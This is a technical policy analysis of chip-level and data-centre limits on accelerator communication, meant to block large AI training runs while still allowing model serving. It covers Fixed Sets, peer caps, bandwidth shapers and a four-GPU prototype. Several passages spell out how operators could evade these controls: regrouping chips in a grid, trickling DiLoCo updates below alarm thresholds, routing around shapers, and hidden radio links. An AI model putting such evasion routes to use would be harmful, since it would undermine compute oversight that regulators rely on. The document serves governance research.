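In the example BIS gave, a manufacturer would sell accelerators, host processors and network cards as one set, with up to perhaps 256 accelerators linked at high speed. The design would cap traffic between the set and anything outside it at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device would use a cryptographic signature to prove to the others that it belonged to the set, with the private key kept in tamperproof hardware. Buyers could still train small and medium-sized models. BIS also asked how long such designs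 would take to reach the market, what they would cost and whether anyone would want them.

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the Fixed Set, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which argued more broadly for building governance mechanisms into chips. According to Ansari, the CNAS report also discusses the BIS figure, as a limit of less than 1 GB/s on communication between chips outside a pre-authorised pod. That wording could mean a limit for each chip or, as in the BIS example, for the whole pod. With a limit of 1 GB/s per chip, a pod of 256 chips could exchange 256 GB/s with the outside.

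The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99% of the US industry by revenue, responded with a "cautionary note" and no design of its own. It warned that the damage to American suppliers would go well beyond the cost of the mechanism, because customers worried about privacy or US government surveillance might buy elsewhere. It also thought such mechanisms were highly unlikely to be able to track semiconductors, since the industry ships more than a trillion a year.

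The point about tracking doesn't apply to the BIS example, which limits a data rate and doesn't require anyone to know where a chip is. AI accelerators are also a tiny part of the trillion. The point about lost sales is harder to answer, because more than 80% of US semiconductor sales are overseas and a foreign customer who merely suspects surveillance may choose another supplier.

More recent US thresholds still apply to individual chips. In January, BIS (2026) published a rule that allows case-by-case review of sales to China and Macau for chips below set levels of computing performance and memory bandwidth, subject to other conditions. Nvidia's H200 is one of the rule's examples of such a chip.

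### A fixed list of members

In a Fixed Set, someone decides in advance which chips form the pod that may communicate at full speed. One way to build it uses the closed groups described earlier:

1. Before delivery, an authority signs a list of the pod's members, and the manufacturer loads the list into every chip.
2. When a link starts up, the chip carries out a handshake with the device at the other end and compares a digest of that device's list with its own.
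3. If the lists match, the chip opens the link at full speed.
4. If they differ, or the device cannot answer, the chip keeps the link below the outside limit.

The authority could be the manufacturer, an export-control agency or a treaty body. A chip connected to an unlisted device communicates with it slowly, but doesn't shut down or report anyone, so the owner can still load data and manage the pod with ordinary equipment. Offline Licensing, another scheme in the RAND report, is harsher. As Ansari describes it, a GPU whose licence expired would fall to 1% of its computing performance.

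In the earlier example of a hall with 10,000 chips, Fixed Sets of 72 would cut the number of chips reachable through any fast network from 10,000 to 72, if the rule covered every fast path. A job could still use more than 72 chips by spreading over many pods and using the slow links between them. How much that would slow the job depends on the outside limit and the training method.

The list also restricts ordinary business. An owner with two pods of 72 couldn't merge them for a job that needs 144 closely connected chips, and anyone who bought half a pod second-hand couldn't connect those chips to others at full speed. An export agency would see these restrictions as one of the list's benefits, but they would be expensive for a cloud company that rearranges its machines for each customer.

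### A number that an outside body can change

An adjustable peer cap lets the owner choose the members and controls only how many there are. An authorised body signs a message containing the cap, and the chip stores it. The chip counts the different identities it has authenticated. Once the count reaches the cap, the chip refuses further peers or gives them only a slow link. The encrypted-link scheme of O'Gara and colleagues is similar.

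The body could give a hospital a cap of seven peers and a university a cap of 71 on the same model of chip, and could change either cap later. Owners would have no reason to install a message that lowered their cap, so each message would need an expiry date, after which the chip returned to a low built-in cap. The chip would also need a clock that the owner can't set back, or at least a protected counter of its own operating hours.

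On its own, the cap limits only how many peers each chip has. Limiting the number of reachable chips also requires a closed group. The owner chooses the group's members, and the chips check that their member lists match and are no longer than the cap allows.

Even if chips must stay in closed groups, the owner can get around the limit by changing the groups quickly. Suppose each chip may have at most 71 peers at a time, and the owner arranges 5,184 chips in a grid of 72 rows and 72 columns. Each row forms a closed group and adds up its gradients. The chips then regroup by column, and each column adds up the row totals. Every chip now has the sum from all 5,184 chips, although none had more than 71 peers at any moment.

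The chips could prevent this by counting every peer they have had in the past year, or by waiting before they accept a new list. With a one-day delay, each training step on the grid would take at least a day, because the groups must change at least once per step. That would rule out ordinary training, but it would slow low-communication methods less because they combine results rarely. Counting peers over a year is stricter because it also limits occasional regrouping.

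### A limit on the pod's outside traffic

An outside bandwidth limit requires no identities. The operator divides the hardware into pods, and a device at each pod's exit restricts the total traffic. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small version with four Nvidia A100 GPUs in two servers. They wanted to let an AI company prove to an outside party that its chips were serving customers rather than training a new large model.

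In this procedure, an outside verifier proposes a maximum traffic rate between servers. The company can request a higher rate if it can show that its normal work needs one. The company then installs the verifier's monitoring program on every server and attests that the program covers every link and that nobody has altered the readings. The verifier checks the traffic records against the agreed thresholds.

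A monitor raises an alarm when traffic exceeds the permitted rate but doesn't slow the traffic, while a hard limit holds it to that rate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so an operator could send short bursts between readings without triggering the alarm for a high rate. A second alarm, set at 2 GB in an hour, would still catch the accumulated traffic. A hard limit doesn't have this weakness because it applies to every packet.

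Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more elaborate design, which the company has not yet implemented. A traffic shaper, a network device that holds traffic to a set average rate, would restrict the connection out of each pod (in the paper's example, a rack of 72 GPUs). Customers' requests would reach the pods only through a router that picks a pod at random, so one pod couldn't easily send data to a specific other pod. People would also have to inspect the servers for undeclared network equipment, including wireless devices.

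This design burdens the operator more than a Fixed Set does. A pod could only receive requests to a finished model and return the model's answers. If a model needed to search the web or run a program, software outside the pod would do it and submit the result as a new request. Lucid Computing expects the design to be fairly easy for plain text generation and much more disruptive for fine-tuning, interactive debugging and research code.

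BIS wanted buyers to be able to train small and medium-sized models inside the set, whereas Lucid Computing wants to make it uneconomic to train models larger than the current frontier.

An outside bandwidth limit fixes the number of chips reachable at high speed only if someone has checked the wiring. The shaper measures bytes, not the number of chips behind it, which could be 72 or 720. If inspectors confirm that each pod has 72 chips and one exit, the limit has the same effect as a Fixed Set of 72. Like a Fixed Set, it slows a job that spans several pods but doesn't cap the job's size.

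Loading a model can exceed the limit even when the pod will only serve customers. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, serving traffic stayed below their 1 MB/s limit, but the initial transfer of the model to the GPUs exceeded it. They suggest averaging traffic over longer periods, allowing rare bursts, or sending models through a server the verifier trusts.

The phrase "at least one" direction in the BIS request allows another solution, which is to slow only outgoing data. A model would still load at full speed from a storage server. If every pod had this limit, pods couldn't exchange gradients quickly, because each would have to send its own through the slow direction. The drawback is that training inside a pod involves saving large checkpoints, which would also leave slowly.

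### Where to enforce the limit

Each form of limit can go in several places, which handle different traffic and are exposed to different kinds of tampering:

| Place | Traffic it handles | Information about the other end | How an owner might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Its own NVLink and PCIe traffic | Identities of authenticated NVLink peers, but usually no destinations beyond the network card | Attack the chip or its firmware |
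| Network card | Scale-out traffic through that card | Network addresses | Install another card |
| Switch or shaper at the pod's exit | All traffic through that exit | Network addresses, if it reads them | Run a cable around it |
| Management software | Whatever the operator's settings cover | Labels and addresses | Change the settings or the software |

Only a limit built into the accelerator stays with a chip smuggled abroad, so the accelerator is the natural place for a Fixed Set meant to replace an export ban. But a chip can measure only its own traffic. To hold a pod of 256 chips to 1 GB/s in total, each chip would have to be limited to about 4 MB/s, even when the other 255 were sending nothing. The chips could instead pass unused allowance to one another, but this would require another authenticated protocol. A device at the pod's single exit can enforce the total directly.

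A limit in the network card covers traffic between servers, so NVLink would need a separate limit. An owner could also unplug the card, so either the accelerator would have to authenticate the card before giving it fast access to memory, or an inspector would have to seal the server.

Switches are a convenient place to enforce a limit because a few of them cover many chips. An NVLink switch would have to accept only partitions signed by an outside authority, not those the administrator sets. For the slower network, Lucid Computing suggests installing two devices in series, one made by each side of an agreement. Traffic would then have to satisfy both, so neither side could raise the limit by tampering with its own device.

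Limits in management software are the quickest to start with. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that simple monitors and limiters take a couple of person-weeks to deploy, but they call their version "trivially spoofable" because the company being checked controls the servers that produce the measurements. Software limits may still be useful between parties who already trust one another, or as a trial run for a stronger system. A government that expects cheating would need a system that the company can't edit.

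### A limit at the server tray

In 2026 the British company Amodo built a prototype that falls between these options. Its head, writing as tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, describes Amodo as an R&D company in Sheffield that works on AI verification. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the prototype limits bandwidth at the level of the server tray, using data processing units (DPUs). A DPU is a network card with its own processors, so it can run control software separately from the server's host. They take the prototype's success as further evidence that such limits are practical.

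In NVIDIA's reference design for its GB300 generation, each removable tray in a 72-GPU rack contains four GPUs, one DPU, and four network cards for traffic between GPUs (*Appendix B*). The DPU serves the management and storage network (*Networking Hardware*).

A limit on the DPU alone would miss most of the relevant traffic in such a rack, because the four other cards would still carry gradients to other racks and NVLink would still connect the tray to the other 17 in its rack. To make the tray a pod of four chips, the operator would have to disable its NVLink connections to the rest of the rack and either remove the four cards or limit them too. If NVLink stayed in place, the pod would be the whole rack of 72 chips, and data could leave through any of the 18 trays. The verifier would then have to divide the permitted rate among the trays or add up their traffic.

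Nvidia's next generation makes the DPU a better place for the limit. According to Nvidia, the Vera Rubin tray has dedicated connections between the DPU and the network cards, and a system called BlueField Astra uses them to let the DPU manage those cards. A DPU might then be able to control the GPU traffic to other racks as well as the storage traffic. Nvidia built the feature for cloud companies that want secure control of their own networks. To limit the cloud company itself, an outside party would have to control or attest the DPU's software.

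### Replacing a broken chip

Large clusters break down often. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. That makes about 327 hardware faults, or six a day. The rate per GPU per day was

327 / (16,384 × 54) ≈ 0.00037.

At that rate, a pod of 72 chips would have a hardware fault about every 38 days, or every five to six weeks.

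Not every hardware fault requires a new accelerator, because the category also includes cables, switches and parts of the host. Some systems also tolerate broken connections. In AMD's Helios rack, each of the 72 GPUs has 18 connections through separate switch trays, and AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* states that if one path fails, the GPUs stay connected and the job continues. If half of the faults required a new chip, a pod would need one about every 11 weeks. But if technicians replaced a whole tray, one bad GPU would change four identities on the list.

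A Fixed Set has no place for the new chip until someone changes the list. The procedure could run like this:

1. The owner removes the failed chip and reports its identity to the authority.
2. The authority retires that identity, so that no other pod's list can include it.
3. The authority signs a new list that includes the replacement and has a higher version number.
4. Each remaining chip checks the signature, installs the new list and permanently refuses older versions.
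5. The chips repeat their handshakes, and the job continues from its last saved state.

Retiring the old identity matters because an owner might report healthy chips as broken to build another pod from them. Refusing old lists matters too, because otherwise the removed chip could rejoin any members that went back to the previous version. Between the third and fifth steps, chips with different lists will refuse to connect to one another, so the pod has to stop briefly. This interruption is minor if the failure has already stopped the job.

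The delay before the authority responds is more serious. At Meta's rate, a company with 10,000 chips would have nearly four hardware faults a day, and perhaps two would need a new list. If approval took a week, around a dozen pods could be waiting at any time. An authority in a rival country could also delay repairs to apply pressure. The Semiconductor Industry Association raised a similar concern in its 2024 comments, asking BIS to confirm that moving an authorised item elsewhere for repair needs no new authorisation. It argued that a stricter reading would interrupt business for no benefit.

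Spare chips inside the pod reduce the number of requests. A job could use 64 chips in a rack of 72 and keep eight in reserve. Even if every hardware fault at Meta's rate disabled one chip, the spares would last about ten months on average, and the authority could approve replacements in batches. However, a ninth of the chips would start out idle. A shared pool would need fewer spares, but a spare can't simply be on the lists of several pods, because the lists would no longer form closed groups and the spare could pass data between pods.

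An adjustable peer cap could allow some repairs without approval. Each chip would count the different peers it had accepted in the past year, and the cap would include a margin for replacements. At Meta's rate, a pod of 72 chips would have about ten hardware faults a year. If faults occur independently and each requires one new chip, an allowance of 20 replacements would be enough for all but about one pod in a thousand. The owner could choose the replacements but could not regroup chips often enough to run the grid described above. Owners who needed more than 20 replacements would have to apply to the authorised body.

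An outside bandwidth limit makes repair easiest. A technician can replace a failed chip without updating the device at the exit, because that device doesn't use a list of the cluster's chips. Inspectors still have to make sure that the technician doesn't add extra chips or cables. For a data centre under regular inspection, easy repair is a strong reason to prefer a limit that doesn't depend on chip identity.

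### Supporters, sceptics and readiness

The original case for a limit on communication was that it could replace harsher restrictions. Sastry and colleagues argue that it could spare people who need only a small number of chips from a total export ban. CNAS makes a related argument, that controls on how customers use chips could replace broad restrictions that harm American firms. It suggests that the government encourage manufacturers by promising access to export markets for chips with an agreed set of security features. This partly answers the industry's fear of lost sales, because the mechanism would open markets that are otherwise closed, but it would do little to reassure customers in countries that can already buy the chips freely.

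In response to concerns about surveillance, CNAS says that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor "back doors", and that a user could prove specific facts to another party without disclosing sensitive data. A Fixed Set could go further by sending no reports. Monitoring an outside bandwidth limit does produce traffic records, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that these contain amounts and rates rather than content, and that the operator can encrypt all the traffic. Closed firmware would still be a problem for customers.

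Another criticism is that the limit may not stay useful for long. *Building the Pause Button* (2025), by Ramiah and colleagues, calls its long-term value "increasingly questionable" because of advances in distributed training. Ansari quotes this passage and adds that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that further advances could defeat the limit, but they reply that under a reasonable limit, an operator who simply trained for longer would still face a prohibitive delay, perhaps a hundredfold. Both sides agree that the limit's value depends on the training methods available, and an adjustable limit could at least be made stricter as those methods improved.

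Ansari rates limits inside the chip as "speculative", meaning a concept without a clear path to implementation. He rates external limits on cluster size as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Later in 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin reported their working software version and Amodo's tray-level prototype, which fits the near-term rating.

The lower rating now seems somewhat harsh for the part of a Fixed Set that covers NVLink. Ansari wrote in April 2026, relying on a 2025 source, that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs that use several GPUs. Nvidia's encrypted 72-GPU racks now support such jobs, so the main components exist. The rating is more reasonable for the rest of the mechanism, because no manufacturer sells a chip that requires this protection at all times, slows every other path, and resists an owner with physical access.

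External limits could also be in place sooner. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari reports, from the same research, that it would take another four years before enough of the chips in use had it, so broad coverage would come five and a half to eight years after a decision to begin. To shorten the wait, CNAS proposes starting with firmware updates, then introducing chips that show evidence of tampering, and finally chips that resist it. Evidence of tampering is enough where inspectors can visit, but a shaper at the pod's exit would also work there. A limit inside the chip is therefore worth the longer wait mainly for hardware that inspectors can't reach.

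## Setting the pod size and the bandwidth allowed outside it

Wherever the limit is enforced, its designers have to choose how many chips in a pod may communicate at full speed and how fast data may cross the pod's boundary. Most proposals aim to permit serving (running a finished model for users) while making large training runs impractical. The pod therefore has to be big enough to hold a large model but too small to train a frontier model by itself, and the outside link has to be fast enough for text but too slow for the gradients exchanged during training.

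### How many chips serving needs

The minimum pod size depends on how much memory a model needs. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, takes up 671 GB at one byte per parameter and 1.34 TB at two. Three to five Rubin GPUs could hold the parameters, and a few more would hold the intermediate results that the model keeps for each user's conversation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that some of the best models of the time needed about ten chips. At two bytes per parameter, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was already too large for a server with eight H100s.

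Serving a model becomes more efficient when more chips share the work, so Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of around 128 chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a pod of a few dozen GPUs behind one slow network connection. The rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs in Lucid Computing's design has 13.5 TB of fast memory. A model with six trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, would take up 6 TB and leave about 7 TB for users' conversations.

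The useful range of pod sizes therefore runs from a few dozen chips to the low hundreds. A regulator could also choose pods as small as four chips to make the largest models slow to serve as well as slow to train.

### What one pod could train alone

A Blackwell GPU performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and large training runs achieve roughly 40% of the maximum. (Lucid Computing cites 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B.) In a year, a pod of 72 could therefore perform

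72 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

Whether that is too many depends on the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four give numerical thresholds, prohibiting any training run above 10^24 operations (Scher and others), 10^25 (Ramiah and colleagues) or 10^27 (the other two). The table applies the same assumptions about chip speed and utilisation to each limit.

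| Limit on one training run | Time for a pod of 72 to reach it | Largest pod that stays below it for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 161 days | 31 chips |
| 10^25 operations | 4.4 years | 317 chips |
| 10^27 operations | 440 years | About 31,700 chips |

Pod size hardly matters under the loosest limit, because any pod suitable for serving is far too small to reach 10^27. Under the strictest limit, a single rack could exceed it in less than six months, and a pod small enough to comply might be too small to serve large models efficiently.

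Newer chips tighten all these numbers. 72 Rubin GPUs, each training at 40% of its 8-bit speed of 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second, would reach 10^25 operations in under eight months, and the largest pod that stayed below that limit for a year would have 45 chips. Lucid Computing also assumes 8-bit arithmetic for its Blackwell rack, and estimates that the rack does four times as much useful computing as the calculation above assumes.

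Better training methods have a similar effect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a later estimate of about sixfold. Even at the lower rate, two years from now a pod that performs 2.3 × 10^24 operations a year could produce a model that would take about 2 × 10^25 operations today. A pod size written into a treaty would therefore need regular revision, which would be impossible if the size were fixed in the chip at the factory.

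A threshold in operations per second would at least adjust for faster chips. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Scher and Thiergart's report, examines a draft treaty that uses one. The draft would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A pod of 72 Blackwell GPUs has about eleven times that much. The draft also counts chips at the same site as one cluster, so an owner could not avoid registration by dividing a hall into pods with slow links between them.

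Memory limits help the designer a little. Lucid Computing assumes that training takes 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one byte for serving. A rack that comfortably serves a model with six trillion parameters could therefore hold a model with only 0.8 to 1.7 trillion during training. A 671-billion-parameter model would still fit, so the main obstacle to training a model of that size is the pod's speed.

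### Gradients through a narrow link

An owner who wants to train faster than one pod allows has to combine several. Suppose the pods train the 671-billion-parameter model with data parallelism, each holding a full copy. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to 1.34 TB per step in each direction.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin take ten seconds as a reasonable length for a training step. To send and receive 1.34 TB in that time, each pod would need about 134 GB/s each way. This minimum assumes that a central server adds up the gradients. In a ring of many pods, each would send nearly twice as much. A rack with a 100 GB/s network card for each of its 72 GPUs could send 1.34 TB in a fifth of a second, so an ordinary data centre has more than enough bandwidth.

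A limit on the pod's outside traffic changes this completely:

| Outside limit for the pod | Where the figure comes from | Time to send the gradients once | Compared with a ten-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | The 2023 BIS example | 22 minutes | 134 times as long |
| 125 MB/s | Lucid Computing | 3 hours | 1,070 times |
| 1 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 15.5 days | 134,000 times |
| 125 KB/s | Scher and Thiergart | 124 days | 1.07 million times |

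A run of 100,000 such steps takes about twelve days without a limit and would take more than four years at 1 GB/s. Even the loosest of these limits would therefore rule out ordinary data-parallel training across pods. The argument for a stricter limit is that some training methods communicate much less.

Scher and Thiergart derived their limit with such methods in mind, using Llama 3.1 405B:

1. Meta did most of the training with groups of 128 H100s, each group holding one copy of the model. The gradients fill 810 GB and a step took about 6.2 seconds, so each group needs 131 GB/s in each direction.
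2. In low-communication training, groups of chips work alone for many steps and combine results rarely. Scher and Thiergart assume exchanges a hundred times as rare and, through compression, a hundred times as small. The requirement falls to 13.1 MB/s.
3. To slow even that kind of training about a hundredfold, the limit has to be near 131 KB/s. They round it to 1 Mbit/s, or 125 KB/s.

Harack and colleagues adopt the same figure and call it "surprisingly low", though Scher and Thiergart themselves describe it as an illustration. The evidence for hundredfold compression came from fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model. Nobody had shown that the two savings multiply in full in a large training run.

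If they do, the 671-billion-parameter model would also need about 13 MB/s. The limits of 1 GB/s from BIS and 125 MB/s from Lucid Computing would then not slow the run. A limit of 1 MB/s would slow it by a factor of about 13, and a limit of 125 KB/s by a factor of about 107.

Lucid Computing chose a looser limit because it is targeting models about ten times as large as those at the current frontier. A model with 60 trillion parameters would need the memory of at least 36 racks during training, so the racks would have to exchange data continually even with low-communication methods. The company estimates that its design would make such a run at least 350 times as expensive. The estimate doesn't cover models that can be trained in one pod, but the company says the cap and the random router would still stop owners from spreading those runs efficiently over many pods. Scher and Thiergart's assumptions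 cast doubt on this, since their 13 MB/s is about a ninth of the cap. The random router may not help much either, because every pod needs the same combined update and it doesn't matter which pod receives a given piece first.

Pods could also use pipeline parallelism and exchange activations, the intermediate numbers for each token, which are smaller than gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods that train a very deep model with only 5,000 activations per token between layers. At two bytes each, a token takes 10,000 bytes, so a 125 KB/s link carries 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised this a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run, which processed 2.6 million tokens per second. With the same compression, it would be 260 times slower at 1 MB/s, but only about twice as slow at 125 MB/s. A design with the looser cap therefore depends heavily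 on the random router.

A strict limit also makes hidden connections more valuable. Scher and Thiergart note that 500 Mbit/s, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed run. That is 62.5 MB/s, or 500 times their proposed limit. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a conductive shell that blocks radio signals.

### The bandwidth that serving needs

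The limit can't go arbitrarily low, because questions have to get in and answers have to get out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that current hardware can process at most about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU with DeepSeek-R1. At two bytes per token, a pod of 72 needs

72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes per second,

or about 1.4 MB/s. Training across pods needs about 93,000 times as much in each direction.

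In 2024 Scher and Thiergart found an even larger gap, a factor of 1.5 million, because they estimated that a pod of 128 H100s would need only 85 KB/s to serve Llama 3.1 405B. Much of the difference comes from serving speed. They started from a test in which 16 GPUs read 5,000 tokens per second, about 310 per GPU. The newer estimate is about thirty times as high, partly because DeepSeek-R1 uses only some of its experts for each token. This reduces the compute needed to serve the model, but it doesn't reduce synchronisation traffic correspondingly, because the gradients still cover every expert.

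As a result, Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 KB/s now looks too tight. Without compression, it would hold the 72-chip pod to about 9% of its maximum text traffic. They think compression could probably reduce text to less than one bit per token, in which case the same pod would need no more than 90 KB/s. Real systems also add overhead from encryption, message headers and repeated transmissions. Lucid Computing allows four bytes per token and triples the total to cover this overhead, giving 5 or 6 MB/s of incoming text for a busy rack.

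The pod size and the bandwidth limit also depend on each other. A bigger pod serves more users and needs more outside bandwidth, but a given model's gradients stay the same size. By the same estimate of 20 KB/s per GPU, a pod of 1,000 chips would need 20 MB/s for text. At that limit, it could send the 671-billion-parameter model's gradients in 19 hours rather than 15.5 days, and it could also do more training between exchanges. Smaller pods therefore allow a stricter limit.

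### A test on four GPUs

These limits were based mainly on calculations until July 2026, when Sarbakysh and Moskvin published measurements from their prototype. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, and a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link between them. The servers had no NVLink, so GPUs in the same server exchanged data over PCIe at up to about 32 GB/s. A small program on each server counted the bytes and packets crossing the Ethernet link, and the researchers averaged the rates over five minutes.

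They compared ordinary training, several kinds of serving, and a run with DiLoCo, the best-known low-communication method:

| Workload | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion parameters | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
| Images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
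| Five-second videos | Wan2.2 | Short bursts below 1 MB/s |
| DiLoCo training | Llama 3.1 8B | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, with nothing between them |

Both ordinary training runs split the model's parameters across all four GPUs, so parameters and gradients had to cross the link in every step, which kept it busy throughout. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model and Llama 3.1 8B is not, so the result doesn't depend on one type of design.

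Based on these measurements, Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed either an alarm or a hard limit at 1 MB/s between servers, in addition to the alarm at 2 GB in an hour. Ordinary training exceeded 1 MB/s by a factor of at least 2,000.

The image and video results address Scher and Thiergart's concern that a strict bandwidth limit might rule out models that produce anything larger than text, and that many pods might have to stop producing images altogether. Video needed less bandwidth than images because each clip takes so long to compute.

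The summary "below 1 MB/s" understates how close image traffic came to the limit. Traffic peaked at 700 KB/s when the test server received one request every two seconds. At one request per second, the peaks would have been near 1.4 MB/s if the server kept up. Even 700 KB/s, sustained for an hour, would add up to 2.5 GB and trigger the volume alarm. A busy but honest image service could therefore cause false alarms. The company could negotiate a higher limit, but each increase would also leave more room for training.

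The figures also apply to servers with two GPUs. At the same rate per server, 72 GPUs producing images would send about 25 MB/s, so the 1 MB/s limit can't be applied directly to a pod of 72. That limit is slightly below even Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own estimate of what such a pod needs for text.

### The DiLoCo run

In the DiLoCo test, each server trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B for 500 steps before exchanging updates with the other. This cut the total traffic between the servers from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the method preserved training progress. Their alarm still detected it easily because each exchange produced a burst at least 150 times the permitted rate.

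That run made no attempt to hide the bursts. A more careful operator could have sent each update slowly over the following hours. At 0.5 MB/s, which is low enough to avoid both alarms, the operator could have sent the same 100 GB in about 56 hours, provided that the training could tolerate the wait. The ordinary run would have moved its 10 TB in roughly an hour and a half at 2 GB/s. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would still have let the operator send the 100 GB in about 28 hours.

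Most of this is due to the model's small size. One copy of its updates takes only 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 100 GB covers a handful of exchanges. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the same number of exchanges at 0.5 MB/s would take more than six months, and a full training run would need many more of them. The prototype is therefore evidence that a simple monitor can detect unmodified DiLoCo, but it provides little evidence about detecting an operator who spreads out the traffic or compresses the updates.

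### What the prototype leaves untested

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that four GPUs and small models are a poor substitute for a production cluster, which may serve one model from dozens of chips and use several kinds of parallelism. Their monitor covered only the main Ethernet card and the PCIe connections. A real one would also have to cover management networks and any other cards. A dishonest operator could also have changed the readings.

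They also did not test two common kinds of training that use little bandwidth. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks like serving, and only a small part updating its parameters. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. If the added parameters amounted to a thousandth of the 671-billion-parameter model, their gradients would fill 1.34 GB and cross a 1 MB/s link in 22 minutes, compared with 15.5 days for the full model's gradients. Scher and Thiergart mention that future developers may spend most of their computing on generating training data with existing models. A bandwidth limit would barely slow that work.

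The prototype measures traffic between servers without involving the GPUs, so it does not test a rule inside a chip. Firmware on one of these A100s could have read its PCIe traffic, but that total would have combined data for the GPU next to it with data for the other server. A 1 MB/s threshold on that total would have stopped the two GPUs in one server from sharing even a legitimate model.

### Loading a model

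Serving the model stayed within the prototype's 1 MB/s limit, but loading it did not, because a model's parameters are about as large as its gradients. Under Scher and Thiergart's limit, a pod would need 75 days to load Llama 3.1 405B.

One proposal is a physical switch that opens a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, with cameras and inspectors to check its position. However, a pod could use the same connection to take part in training. At 50 GB/s, an ordinary data-centre rate, it could send the update for a 671-billion-parameter model in 27 seconds. With ten-second training steps, exchanges would be about 17,000 steps apart, far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo test, so the method might work badly, but a designer should not rely on that.

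Opening the fast connection only to incoming data would be safer, for the same reason as the one-way limit that the BIS request allows. Combined updates could still arrive quickly, but the trusted server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest would stop them by checking that each incoming file was an approved model before passing it on. This would be a burden for companies that change models often, because each new version would need approval.

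### Other work that a limit would block

Scientific computing uses many of the same chips. Ansari lists climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling as work that a power meter alone can't distinguish from AI training. A bandwidth limit works without distinguishing them, but it affects some kinds of work more than others. A bank that runs a million independent simulations probably wouldn't notice the limit, because it can divide them among pods and collect short results at the end. The same is probably true of a chemist who can simulate separate molecules in separate pods.

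A large weather model is different because neighbouring regions affect each other at every time step. Suppose each pod simulates a block of air with 2,000 cells along each side and stores ten values of eight bytes for each cell. The block takes up 640 GB, which fits easily in a 72-chip rack. At each time step, however, the pod has to send the outermost layer of cells on all six faces to its neighbours, about 1.9 GB in total. The table compares this example with the other kinds of work under each limit:

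| Work in a pod of 72 chips | 125 KB/s | 1 MB/s | 125 MB/s | 1 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, uncompressed | 9% of full speed | 69% | Full speed | Full speed |
| Images, at the prototype's peak rate per server | 0.5% of full speed | 4% | Full speed | Full speed |
| Loading a 671 GB model | 62 days | 8 days | 1.5 hours | 11 minutes |
| Exchange for one weather time step | 4 hours | 32 minutes | 15 seconds | 2 seconds |

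A weather forecast with thousands of time steps would be useless at 1 MB/s and slow even at 125 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list weather simulation among the uses they did not test. They also note that AI companies use many of their chips for experiments, whose traffic may not resemble that of a final training run or ordinary serving.

The looser limits accommodate most of this work but also allow low-communication training of models that fit in one pod. One compromise is to set limits by use. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and adding oversight for pods that handle larger files. They would also set separate limits for each direction, so that a model could accept images and video but return only text. A weather service would need a higher limit in both directions, and an inspector would have to confirm that its pods were simulating the weather.

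## Testing the limit against training over slower networks

A limit on communication restricts training only if developers can't rearrange the work to communicate less. They have been rearranging it this way since 2022, first because US export rules slowed the links on some chips, and later because they wanted to train across distant sites.

### The 600 GB/s threshold

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it reached thresholds for both computing performance and communication. The communication threshold was 600 GB/s, counted in both directions over all the chip's connections except those to its memory. Nvidia's A100 reached that figure with NVLink alone, and the newer H100 had 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

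Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic speed for training as the A100 and H100 but only 400 GB/s of NVLink. An H800 had another 128 GB/s over PCIe, so its total of 528 GB/s stayed below the threshold. The rule did not limit how many of these chips a buyer could connect.

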